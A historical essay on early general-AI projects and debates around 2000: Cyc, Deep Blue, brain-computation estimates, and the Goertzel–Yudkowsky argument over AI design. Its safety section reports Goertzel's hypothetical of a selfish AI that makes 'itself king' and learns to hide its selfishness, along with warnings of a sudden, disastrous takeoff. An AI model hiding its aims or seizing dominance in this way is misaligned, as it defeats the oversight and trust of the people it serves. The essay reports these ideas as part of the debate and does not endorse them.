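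Cyc's knowledge base grew to about 20 times its 2001 size without leading to general intelligence, which favors Yudkowsky's side of this argument. The software developer Stephen Wolfram reached a similar conclusion in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), calling Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for more than logic. Hanson may still be right that intelligence requires a huge amount of detail, but it may also require a better way of holding that detail.

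### What Cyc implied for a small team

Cyc's builders wanted it to learn facts and eventually make discoveries, but they did not plan for it to redesign its own architecture, as a seed AI would. Its failure therefore did not show that self-improvement was impossible, or that no small team could find a design that worked.

Cyc gave some idea of how much work a project would take if people had to supply the knowledge. Ten people working for ten years would put in 100 person-years, as much as Cyc had received by 1995. Webmind would have reached about 200 if it had employed its peak of 50 people throughout its existence. With 100 person-years of work, Lenat's team had produced a program that could not reliably say whether people can run. A small team could succeed only if it needed much less hand-written knowledge than Lenat thought necessary.

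Yudkowsky expected that, but he still wanted people to write the domdules. A domdule for physical objects would have to deal with the melted statue, and he had no working example to show that this was easier than writing rules about it. Yudkowsky would therefore also have to solve the problems Copeland raised in criticizing Cyc.

Goertzel was counting on Webmind to learn from experience, so the cost of Cyc's assertions was a poor guide to the cost of his program. But Lenat and colleagues had argued in 1985 that learning programs had trouble scaling up because they started with too little knowledge of the world. Goertzel needed to show that his program could overcome this problem, and the company failed before it had a finished version to test.

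Lenat was wrong that hand-written rules were the only way to begin. In 1995 he wrote that statistics could not settle what "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but programs that learn from large amounts of text now handle such sentences routinely. This supports learning as a source of common sense, but not any particular design from 2001.

Cyc also provided evidence about how well the builders of such systems could predict their own progress, whatever design they chose. Lenat was an established researcher with two famous programs behind him, a large staff and a detailed plan. He later wrote that he had begun the project knowing he had "little chance of success". Even so, his dates for when Cyc would start learning by itself were wrong by decades. Yudkowsky and Goertzel predicted a larger achievement on a similar or shorter timescale, and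 Yudkowsky had no program.

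## Recent AI successes and faster computers as evidence that general AI was near

By 2000 EURISKO was almost twenty years old and Cyc still lacked common sense, but people who expected general AI soon could point to newer results. The best known was a computer's victory over the world chess champion. They could also point to the speed of computers, which was rising so regularly that some researchers thought they could predict when hardware would match a human brain.

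### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match. An earlier version had lost to him 4–2 in 1996.

Deep Blue chose its moves by a method that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chips, explained it in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). The computer tries each legal move, each legal reply to it, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the positions it reaches, then works backwards, assuming each player will choose the best option available.

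Suppose the computer has two possible moves. The opponent's replies to the first lead to scores of 0 and 1, and the replies to the second lead to −2 and 3. The opponent will pick the lower score each time, so the first move is worth 0 and the second −2, and the computer plays the first. Once the computer finds the reply worth −2, it can drop the second move without looking at the other reply. If a program examines good moves first, this shortcut lets it look about twice as far ahead.

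Deep Blue had 480 special chips and searched about 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion for each move. It normally looked about six moves ahead for each player, and up to 20 where one side's threats limited the other's choices.

Deep Blue's speed was not enough to beat Kasparov in 1996. They were level after four games, but Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses and easily won the last two. For the rematch, the team put as much chess knowledge as it could on the chips. It also made the weight given to each feature of a position adjustable, and changed these weights between games. Hsu wrote that "computers have no common sense", so his team also had to supply knowledge that chess books leave out.

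In "Singularity Analysis", Yudkowsky had cited Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, as proof that enough brute-force computing can improve quality. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, went further in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He noted that Kasparov had seen signs of an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue's play, while its builders claimed no intelligence for it. Moravec sided with Kasparov, arguing that the evidence for a mind is what a machine does, not how it works. He made the same argument about EQP, a program that in 1996 took five weeks on an ordinary computer to prove an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

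Even if Moravec was right, neither program's ability carried over to other subjects. Chess and algebra, like EURISKO's war game, have exact rules, but most problems people face do not. Deep Blue's computing power was also specialised. Moravec himself calculated that an ordinary computer would have needed 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to match Deep Blue at chess, while Deep Blue had only about a thousand MIPS for any other purpose.

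### Copycat and speech recognition

Copycat, one of the five "big wins" that Yudkowsky listed for Hanson in 1998, solved puzzles about strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *iijjkk* change to? One answer is *iijjll*, which treats each pair as a single letter. Another is *iijjkl*, which changes only the last letter. Copycat could give either, as well as odder answers such as *iijjdd*, because its choices were partly random.

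Hofstadter and Mitchell explained in *The Copycat Project* that the program's behaviour emerged from many small actions by pieces of code that examined different parts of the strings. One piece might detect that *j* follows *i* in the alphabet, another that two neighbouring letters were the same and could form a group, and another that a group in one string could correspond to a letter in the other. The program answered when enough of these findings fitted together.

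Copycat could stretch a concept to fit a new case, which Cyc did badly. But its makers had supplied its concepts, such as "successor" and "group", and it dealt only with the 26 letters of the alphabet. Yudkowsky's design most needed a way to form new concepts, which Copycat did not provide.

Peter McCluskey replied that Copycat, EURISKO and HEARSAY II did not look enough like big wins to deserve serious consideration. If advances like these brought about the Singularity, he wrote, the average person would take a century or so to notice. He added that, after half a century of research, it was hard to show that neural networks had helped AI. That remark looks mistaken in hindsight, but in 1998 Yudkowsky had no general-purpose program to cite against it.

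Yudkowsky put speech recognition in a different category, as a field where researchers had the right principles and were improving slowly because they lacked computing power. Moravec's example was Sphinx II, which a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It could recognize several thousand words spoken by any English speaker, using a 15-MIPS workstation and 100 MIPS of special circuitry. The system learned statistical patterns from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, so programmers did not have to describe by hand how each word sounds. By 1998 people could buy dictation programs for their home computers.

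Moravec saw the same pattern in programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, the good ones relied on hand-written detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, trainable programs appeared, and the best of them learned everything from examples. He thought learning was better than "overburdened programmers" at adjusting large numbers of settings.

This was good evidence that AI could improve as computers got faster, but it was also evidence against trying to write a mind by hand. It showed almost no progress on the problem of meaning. A dictation program can type "The box is in the pen" correctly without knowing which kind of pen could hold a box.

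### Evolved circuits

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported that he had evolved an electronic circuit. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections can be changed by loading a different string of ones and zeros. These strings were the candidates in an evolutionary algorithm, according to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*.

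The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), a computer tested candidate designs on the chip itself and, after thousands of generations, found one that worked. The circuit had no clock, the regular pulse that digital circuits normally use to keep time. Some parts that looked unnecessary to a human engineer turned out to be essential.

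Leitl cited circuits of this kind in his May 2000 reply to Yudkowsky. He wrote that evolution could solve a small problem with a much more compact design than a person would produce, though he admitted that "so far this doesn't scale" to very complex tasks. He did not expect any machine except evolvable hardware to reach even the intelligence of a mouse or rat. De Garis was more optimistic. Although telling two tones apart was a very small step towards a superior brain, he wrote in Times Higher Education's *Cutting edge* (1999) that evolvable hardware was making it possible to build brains superior to ours.

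John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, produced more impressive designs with genetic programming, which evolves programs or the instructions for building something. In 1996 a member of the Extropians list forwarded Koza's message *FYI*, which announced three papers on evolved circuits. One paper's title described an amplifier and other results as "competitive with human performance".

Koza came to use patents as the standard for his evolved designs. Until early 2001, the designs had matched only inventions from patents filed between 1917 and 1974. That August he told MIT Technology Review, in *Origin of the Patents* (2001), that he now had two matches with very recent patents and was working on four more. A news story posted to the Extropians list the same month, *Darwinian genetic programming creates invention machine*, said his computer had taken three days to recreate a radio tuner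 that IBM had patented in April after months of development. Koza's group eventually counted 21 evolved designs that matched patented inventions. Eleven infringed the patents, and the other ten did the same job in a different way.

Patents were a better standard than a researcher's own opinion because other people had already judged the originals to be inventions. But Koza still had to specify what each circuit should do in a form the computer could score. EURISKO's fleets could also be scored, but nobody had a comparable way to score a mind. Koza also concentrated on fields where no known mathematical method gives a quick solution, which is where blind search compares best with human engineers.

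As evidence of what evolution could design, these results supported Leitl more than Yudkowsky, who planned to evolve only small parts of his AI. In 1998 Yudkowsky had argued that there would be enough computing power to build one self-improving AI long before there was enough to run a thousand evolving ones. Testing a thousand candidates at once would take about ten more doublings of computing power, or ten years if power doubled annually and twenty if it doubled every two years. His argument was sound if people could write the first AI themselves, but Leitl denied that they could.

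### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec attributed AI's slow progress to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became vastly more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers spent their budgets on ever cheaper machines. From 1990 that power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998. He wrote that machines could suddenly read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

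He estimated how much further they had to go by comparing computers with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image.
2. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. That is 1,000 MIPS.
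3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This method has the advantage of measuring the useful work a piece of nerve tissue does, not every chemical event inside it. Its weakness is the third step, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina. Five years earlier, in *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) had arrived at a tenth of this figure. He later explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had scaled up by the number of neurons.

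Moravec thought chess supported the new estimate. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was about a thirtieth of it, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as reasonable. By Hsu's figures, Deep Blue was equivalent to 8 million MIPS, not 3 million. Hsu also thought a redesigned chip, searching at about a seventh of Deep Blue's speed, might let a desktop computer beat the champion. The computing power needed to match Kasparov therefore depended on how well people wrote the chess program, and was weak evidence about his brain.

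Other estimates started from the connections between neurons. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as an upper limit and Moravec's figure as a lower one. Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, counted signals between small columns of brain cells and got 10¹⁶. In *UPLOAD*, Leitl (1997) assumed a detailed simulation that updated every connection a thousand times a second and got 10²⁰, which he estimated would need a trillion PCs of the time.

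| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1993 | Work done by the retina, scaled up by neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Work done by the retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns of brain cells | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Signals between neurons | 10¹⁷ |
| Leitl, 1997 | Detailed simulation of every connection | 10²⁰ |

The highest estimate is ten million times the lowest, but they are not all estimates of the same thing. Leitl was estimating the computing power needed to copy a particular brain, and in *Neurons vs. Transistors* (Leitl, 1999) he wrote that this required many orders of magnitude more than an evolved AI. Billy Brown drew this distinction in April 2000, after Paul Hughes, another list member, cited a study in which a processor had taken almost an hour to simulate one neuron firing once. Brown replied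 that simulating the physics of the electrons in his old PC would also take enormous computing power, yet a modern computer could easily do the PC's work. He argued that the relevant measure for AI was how much useful computation a neuron did, and he thought Moravec's estimate was probably within a factor of 10 to 100 of the truth.

That was a reasonable judgement. A later review published by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, though it stressed that the science was far from settled.

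Leitl still thought Moravec's "notorious underestimates" reflected badly on AI. In October 1998 Leitl doubted that even 10,000 fast computers working together could act intelligently, however carefully people programmed them. In September 2000 he wrote that nobody knew how much biological computing a PC was equivalent to, but he doubted it was "more than a primitive insect". Moravec's estimate was similar. He compared a 100-MIPS robot to a housefly, which would make a fast PC of 2000, with about 1,000 MIPS, equivalent to about ten houseflies. The two men disagreed much more about how far AI still had to go.

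### From computing power to dates

Moravec expected human-like robots to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The computing power that $1,000 could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Starting in 1998, that would take until about 2016 if power doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months and 2033 if it doubled every two years, and Moravec chose the 2020s.

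Bostrom asked when the first supercomputer would be powerful enough to match the human brain, whatever it cost. The fastest at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. Speeds had to double about six times to reach his lower estimate of the brain's processing power and about sixteen times to reach his upper one. Using doubling times of 12 and 18 months, he estimated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper figure between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to another ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

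These dates did not rule out Yudkowsky's target of 2010. If Moravec's estimate was right and computer power doubled every year, about 50 ordinary PCs would together match a brain in 2010. If it doubled every two years, about 3,000 would be needed. In 2001 Yudkowsky cut his own estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which would have made the task easier still. With the same cut to Moravec's figure, 10 to 100 fast PCs of the time could match a brain. With the same cut to Bostrom's upper figure, it would still take 10,000 to 100,000. Whether a small institute could expect to afford the hardware therefore depended almost entirely on which estimate of the brain's computing power it started from.

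### What faster computers could not supply

All these calculations estimate when enough computing power will exist, not what program to run on it. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) treated the two problems separately. Bostrom could plot the speed of computers on a graph, but he wrote that it was harder to analyse rigorously how long the software would take. His main proposal was to learn how the brain works and copy its methods. In 1998 he had estimated that this would take about fifteen years, a figure he called "a wild guess". In 2000 he concluded that human-level AI within fifty years was a serious possibility, though he granted that nothing yet resembled a machine with general intelligence.

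Moravec also allowed time for more than hardware development. He expected cheap computers with the power of a brain in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

Hanson thought Moravec had chosen fields that made computing power look more important than it was. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), he pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought progress there depended on fast computers. They worked instead, as Lenat did, on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Progress in chess, vision and speech could not show that faster computers would solve those problems. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would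 also speed up the gathering of that knowledge, Moravec said only that computing power was the main limit for the time being.

Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in Poland who also commented on the paper, was surprised by how much it emphasized speed. He wrote that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that would draw logical inferences very fast, but had achieved little. A program also needs the right structure, which was relatively simple to find for chess, harder for the board game Go and harder still for everyday thinking.

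Optimists could reply that the separate successes were adding up. In April 2000 Robert Bradbury, another member of the Extropians list, named more than a dozen things that computers did better than brains, including arithmetic, spell-checking, translation ("coming slowly") and almost every game except Go. He also included driving, because a van had steered itself 95 percent of the time on a trip across the country, though this fell short of what a human driver could do. He thought the main abilities still missing were pattern recognition, common-sense knowledge and understanding language. These abilities were much of what people meant by general intelligence, and each item on his list had needed its own program.

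Dan Clemmensen, an engineer at a networking company, made an extreme version of the hardware argument. He guessed that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power without restricting it to chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming. By Moravec's estimate, such a machine would have had only a thirtieth of the brain's power, but Clemmensen's joke rightly implied that programming was the hard part.

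The first of Bostrom's hardware dates could soon be checked. In an October 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This showed that the hardware could arrive on schedule without anyone knowing how to build general AI with it. It did not show that more computing power wouldn't help AI researchers, since few of them could use such a machine.

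Moravec doubted that a small team could make up for its size with bigger computers. In his exchange with Hanson, he imagined 1,000 researchers with a 100-MIPS computer each. If the price of computing halved every year, their machines would reach the power of a brain in year 20. If their sponsor kept only ten of them and gave each a supercomputer, their machines would reach that power in year 14. But he did not think ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depended on luck, and luck depended on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model could not determine the best team size without a figure for how many trials the work would take, and nobody had one.

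## What the small general-AI projects said of one another's designs

By 2001 most people trying to build general AI thought computers were fast enough, or nearly so. Goertzel called the hardware of the day "barely adequate" for a complete AI system, and Peter Voss wrote a year later that existing technology was good enough. But these researchers disagreed about what program to run. Their longest argument, between Goertzel and Yudkowsky, took place on SL4 in April and May 2002.

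### The designs

Goertzel designed Webmind as a network of small programs that he called actors. Some were nodes, and others were links that recorded how nodes were related, such as by resemblance. There were about a hundred kinds of node and a dozen kinds of link. Actors passed attention to related actors, looked for regularities in one another, and created new actors to record what they found. To save memory, the system would delete the least useful actors, so it might keep the generalisation that birds fly but not its records of particular birds. Novamente, Webmind's successor, also stored its thoughts as structures of nodes and links.

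Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A modality is a system, such as vision, that turns raw input into features the rest of the mind can use. Concepts are generalisations from what the modalities present, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation is a train of thoughts. Members of SL4 called the theory DGI. Yudkowsky wrote the paper as a chapter for *Real AI*, a much-delayed book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin, so Goertzel commented on it as both an editor and a rival.

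*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter in the same book, described a prototype that would keep everything it learned in a single adaptive network, with no separate database of facts. Voss wanted to reach roughly the level of an animal first and leave language, abstract thought and logic for later. He called this a form of seed AI with two phases. Programmers would first write the basic skills the system needed in order to learn, and the system would deliberately improve its own design once it understood that design well enough. He left out some of the algorithms because they were proprietary, which limited what others could say about them.

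### Two definitions of a pattern

The SL4 argument about patterns began with Yudkowsky's claim that evolution, search trees and neural networks are "generic", because a programmer can apply them to anything, but that they usually solve only a tiny fraction of the cases. Goertzel replied that all such methods have a kind of general intelligence, and that their problem is that they use too many resources. In *Patterns and intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) traced the disagreement to what each meant by a pattern.

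In *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, an essay written a month earlier, Goertzel (2002) defined a process P as a pattern in X if P produces X, at least approximately, and is simpler than X. The usual mathematical measure of an object's simplicity is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. For example, the instruction "write 01 half a million times" is a pattern in a string of a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, because it produces the whole string and is far shorter. A typical random string of the same length contains no such pattern, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.

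Yudkowsky defined Y as a pattern in X if Y gives a useful approximation to X and takes less computing than X. A long program that finishes in a second can therefore be a better pattern than a short one that runs for a century.

He also wanted to replace similarity with usefulness. Two programs may calculate the same series of numbers in completely different ways, and either can stand in for the other. A copy of a program with one instruction blanked out looks almost identical to the original but may be worthless. An AI that judged by appearance would choose the damaged copy over the different program that works. But usefulness depends on what the AI is trying to do, so his definition only made sense for a pattern inside a working AI with goals.

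The cost definition also showed why it is hard for a program to speed itself up. Yudkowsky imagined adding a small piece of code that checks whether a concept is relevant to what the AI is considering. Suppose each check uses 1 unit of computing, and each check that finds the concept relevant saves a search that would have used 1,000 units. If the concept is relevant once in 100 checks, the AI uses 100 units to save 1,000. If it is relevant once in 10,000 checks, the AI uses 10,000 units to save 1,000, and the added code makes it slower.

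Yudkowsky concluded that a method adds to general intelligence only if it greatly reduces the computing power needed to solve a wide range of problems. Evolution's ability to solve them in principle, given unlimited computing power, was not enough.

Goertzel had already mostly agreed that these methods were impractical. His essay described an ideal AI, based on work by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, that searches through every program up to some enormous length for a short one that would have achieved its goals in the past. He thought a programmer could write it in a few hundred lines, but running it would take absurd amounts of memory and processing. Genetic programming makes the search more manageable, but he guessed that "millennia might be an optimistic estimate" for getting a real system to achieve complex goals. He expected neural networks to be slower still. Both men therefore rejected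 these methods as the basis of an AI, and disagreed mainly about whether to call them intelligent.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Yudkowsky used chess to show that the definitions of a pattern could lead to opposite conclusions. He asked whether Kasparov or Deep Blue had the stronger chess patterns, given that they played about equally well. If a pattern is a simpler way to produce the same thing, Deep Blue's were stronger, because its method is vastly simpler than whatever goes on in a grandmaster's brain. But if a pattern is a way to produce the same thing with less computation, Kasparov's were enormously stronger, because according to Yudkowsky he searched only 1.8 moves a second while Deep Blue searched 2 billion.

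Yudkowsky's figure for Deep Blue, two billion positions a second, was ten times the 200 million that Hsu had published. He gave no source for his figure of 1.8 positions a second for Kasparov. A speaker in Partisan Review (2000) guessed that Kasparov could consider between a few dozen and a few hundred positions in the time he had for a move. That is roughly consistent with Yudkowsky's rate, which gives 360 positions in 200 seconds. With Hsu's figure, Deep Blue would search about 110 million positions for each one Kasparov considered, instead of the 1.1 billion that Yudkowsky's figures imply, but the correction doesn't change Yudkowsky's verdict.

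However, the number of positions is a poor measure of how much computing a player does, because a brain may do a huge amount of work on each one. By Moravec's estimates, a whole human brain could do about thirty times as much computing as Deep Blue. If Kasparov used more than a thirtieth of his brain for chess, his method took more computing than Deep Blue's, and Deep Blue had the stronger pattern under Yudkowsky's definition as well. Yudkowsky partly acknowledged this difficulty, since he doubted that anyone could measure Kasparov's "search" in this way.

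Goertzel objected that his own definition allowed several kinds of simplicity, including a short running time, and that Yudkowsky's version was a special case of it. If Goertzel measured simplicity by running time, the two definitions would largely agree about chess. Yudkowsky answered the next day that simplicity was the special case. He also thought the choice of words mattered in practice, because a builder seeking simplicity would look for different things than one seeking complexity that makes problems easier.

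### Problems that can be solved in steps

Yudkowsky then tried to make his own idea more exact by defining the distance between two points in a search as the computing power a particular system needs to get from one to the other. Suppose an AI has to go from P to Q and then from Q to R, and each step takes 1,000 attempts. If it can tell that Q is progress, it needs about 2,000 attempts, because it can continue from there. If it can't, it has to try every second step after every first step, which takes about 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, attempts.

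Yudkowsky called a problem "manageable" if solving its easy parts makes the hard parts solvable. Evolutionary algorithms similarly need a score that rewards partial progress. He extended the idea to learning, arguing that an AI's environment should offer problems it can solve in steps and let it acquire expertise in steps, with simple skills making complex ones easier to learn. The highest level he described was a seed AI whose improvements to itself make further improvements manageable.

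He thought AI projects usually failed because their developers saw only the immediate problem and wrote code to solve it directly. He compared this to running headlong into a thick wall of rubber cement.

Yudkowsky described a bottleneck more clearly here than he had to Hanson in 1998. A self-improving program gets stuck when every useful change requires several steps and the first ones bring no visible gain. But he did not calculate a distance for any real program, so he could not tell from the theory whether his own design would get stuck. Goertzel's mathematics had the same weakness. Goertzel wrote in his essay that nobody had yet used the formal definitions for a calculation or a proof.

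### Imagery, concepts and introspection

Much of the debate was about how people think, which both men used as a guide to building an AI. Yudkowsky argued that nearly all thinking uses mental imagery, even of abstract things that have no appearance or sound. He cited an experiment in which rats learned to press one lever for two flashes or two sounds, and another for four flashes or four sounds. When they got two flashes together with two sounds, they pressed the lever for four. This suggests that rats have a sense of number that works across vision and hearing, but it is much weaker evidence that people do advanced mathematics with imagery.

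Goertzel thought imagery was only one kind of abstract thought. He pointed out that visual thinking works well for calculus but less well for abstract algebra, whose symmetries are unlike those of the three-dimensional world. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he complained that DGI used words such as "perception" in unusual ways without defining them explicitly enough, and that it relied too much on Yudkowsky's introspection. He thought people throughout cognitive science and serious AI talked past one another in the same way, and that this was one reason progress was so slow.

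Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where new concepts come from. Goertzel wanted Novamente to create them by recombining the contents of existing concepts, through inference and a process like evolution. Yudkowsky thought people formed concepts by generalising from imagery, and that an AI should start the same way. He wrote that recombining concepts might be a good extra ability but "can't stand on its own". Goertzel agreed, but said the same of Yudkowsky's design, DGI. He thought it was "fine for dogs and bunnies" but left out what makes human thinking special.

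The evidence on both sides was thin. Goertzel said many of his concepts felt as if they came from combining others, and he cited the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. Yudkowsky reasonably asked how anyone could tell by introspection whether their brain was mixing its internal representations. He had not read Edelman, but doubted that the brain could copy a long-lasting structure from one area to another.

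Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed even about ordinary trains of thought. Yudkowsky wrote out six sentences that someone might think while finishing a paper and wanting ice cream, and said that they would come one at a time. Goertzel answered that the first three seemed to him simultaneous, and that he would need very hard neurological proof to believe otherwise. In May, Yudkowsky suggested an explanation for the disagreement. He said that a person can want ice cream and notice a spelling mistake at the same time, but can silently pronounce only one sentence at a time. He thought Goertzel was picturing Novamente, in which many structures were active at once.

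Novamente and DGI differed in how they treated concepts and complicated thoughts. As an example, Goertzel made up a class of functions, defined by a limit on their third derivative, and said that he had a new concept as soon as he thought of it. Yudkowsky said that it wasn't much of a concept until it had a name, and called it a "dodomorphic fizzbin". Novamente could treat any structure of nodes and links as a single node, so for Goertzel a concept and a complicated thought were the same kind of thing. In DGI they belonged to different levels, and the AI had to turn a thought into a concept before it could easily use that thought as part of others.

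Yudkowsky made his strongest criticism in the same May message. He said Novamente represented a thought about a cat by making a cat symbol more active, without forming anything like the picture that appears in the visual part of a person's brain. He thought its concepts had no internal structure to manipulate, which was close to his old complaint about Cyc. He told Goertzel that "you're doing everything wrong", but said he might have misunderstood the design. Yudkowsky himself had no program to show that concepts built from imagery would work any better.

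### Learning from the Internet

Goertzel expected his AI to grow up on the Internet, but Yudkowsky thought this could not work. Yudkowsky borrowed a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had likened giving symbols meaning to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He argued that web pages would be just as meaningless to an AI without senses. It could detect some structure in links and directories, but he thought that structure was too simple to teach it much and the useful content was too complex for it to learn.

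Goertzel replied that the Internet was more than web pages, and that an AI could start with financial prices and biological databases, then move on to closely related text, such as financial news. This was the kind of step-by-step learning plan Yudkowsky had asked for. Goertzel noted that programs already did most trading and most analysis of biological data. Yudkowsky answered that trading and biology were utterly different environments with different regularities, and that the AI would need different built-in abilities for each. He thought Goertzel grouped them together only because a computer could reach both over the same network.

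The two men were arguing about how much an AI can learn with one general method. Large language models have since learned a great deal about the world from text alone, so the dictionary argument was too strong. But the models used vastly more computing power than either man had, and their success is weak evidence of whether Novamente could have learned in the order Goertzel proposed.

### Criticism of other projects

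In April 2001 Goertzel reviewed competing projects and found no evidence that anyone else had a serious and comprehensive design for a digital mind. He criticized de Garis's project for concentrating on hardware for evolving neural networks without a clear account of how to get intelligence out of it. He thought the hardware might be useful as a component of Webmind.

Rodney Brooks's Cog project at MIT was starting with animal-like perception and action in a robot, and Goertzel expected it to take decades if it succeeded at all. Voss also planned to start at the level of an animal, but Goertzel wrote that he liked Voss's ideas very much. Goertzel described an Israeli company as a direct competitor. His former colleague Jason Hutchens led its engineers. Goertzel faulted the company for its very small team and for concentrating on learning language statistically instead of on deeper thinking.

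Voss criticised kinds of design without naming their builders. He argued that evolving a general intelligence was particularly difficult because nobody knew how to measure general intelligence on a single scale, so evolution would have no clear target. He added that engineers would find an evolved program hard to understand and repair. His criticism applied directly to de Garis's design and also to Leitl's proposal.

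Voss thought most other designs also stored knowledge badly. Some used fixed networks or databases, and others used loosely connected "agents", which he said often limited learning or created communication bottlenecks. Webmind was a system of agents, so Goertzel had a specific objection to answer. But Voss gave no measurements to show that his own single network avoided the problem.

### Safety and schedules

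The builders had begun arguing about safety earlier. On 1 October 2000, another member of SL4 asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI. He replied that he was not very worried about an AI turning evil from its own motives, but did worry about evil people using AI. He argued that an AI on the Internet would not grow up among predators and prey, and would succeed by being useful to people. Brian Atkins forwarded the message to Leitl the next day and told him that the Singularity Institute should be the least of his worries.

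An extract from Goertzel's forthcoming book, included in the same message, contained a good argument against his own reassurance, since it described how an AI could face pressure to deceive and compete without growing up among predators. He proposed to make each Webmind happier when the others around it were happy, and wrote that simulations supported the idea. But he saw that a single selfish Webmind would have an advantage and could "make itself king", after which people would introduce more selfish ones. He suggested that the others refuse to deal with it, but admitted that they would have trouble recognising selfishness and that selfish Webminds would learn to hide it.

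Goertzel was still unconvinced in 2010. By then the Singularity Institute was warning that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably take off suddenly and lead to disaster. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on such subjects and had found no clear logical argument for the claim, so he had to reconstruct one himself to criticise it.

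The extract also shows how unstable the schedules were. Goertzel wrote in it that Webminds might be able to rewrite their own code "in a decade or so", around 2010. Six months later he expected this by about 2005. He may have written the extract well before he posted it, but Webmind's first version was still unfinished.

Yudkowsky also sometimes sounded less confident than his target dates suggested. In April 2001 he told the journalist Declan McCullagh that he was not necessarily forecasting a large probability of success. He explained in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* that he had chosen the actions with the greatest available probability. This is consistent with setting a deadline of 2010, but harder to reconcile with his probability curve from that October, which showed little chance of the Singularity coming after 2020.

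### The 5 percent remark

That April, McCullagh profiled Yudkowsky for the technology magazine Wired. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) reported that when a researcher started a program he hoped would be like an AI, Yudkowsky said there was a 5 percent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. Readers could easily have taken this as a comment on a rival project.

The program was EURISKO. Yudkowsky later called the report a lie. He said his original remark, on SL4, was that Lenat should have allowed a 5 percent chance of explosive self-improvement when he first switched on a program whose heuristics could modify other heuristics. Yudkowsky added that he had been four years old at the time. He was younger than that, since EURISKO was winning its first tournament in July 1981, when he was one, but he was right that he was too young to have predicted anything when Lenat started the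 program.

McCullagh's version makes Yudkowsky sound as if he had mistaken an ordinary experiment for the end of the world, whereas in his own version Yudkowsky was recommending caution about a new kind of program whose limits nobody had yet measured. Even so, 5 percent looks high, because Lenat already knew that AM had run out of useful ideas, and he had far less computing power than was available in 2001. EURISKO's later failure to improve its own code does not support a figure that high, though it does not prove that the risk was zero beforehand.

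### How much the reviews were worth

Goertzel and Yudkowsky read each other's work more closely than most people would have, and found specific weaknesses, such as undefined terms in Yudkowsky's DGI and thin concepts in Goertzel's Novamente. They still disagreed. Goertzel said that he and Pei Wang, after long discussions at Webmind, had resolved about 75 percent of their differences by agreeing on what their words meant, and had attributed the rest to different intuitions. Yudkowsky guessed that agreeing on terms would resolve only about 25 percent of his differences with Goertzel, or less.

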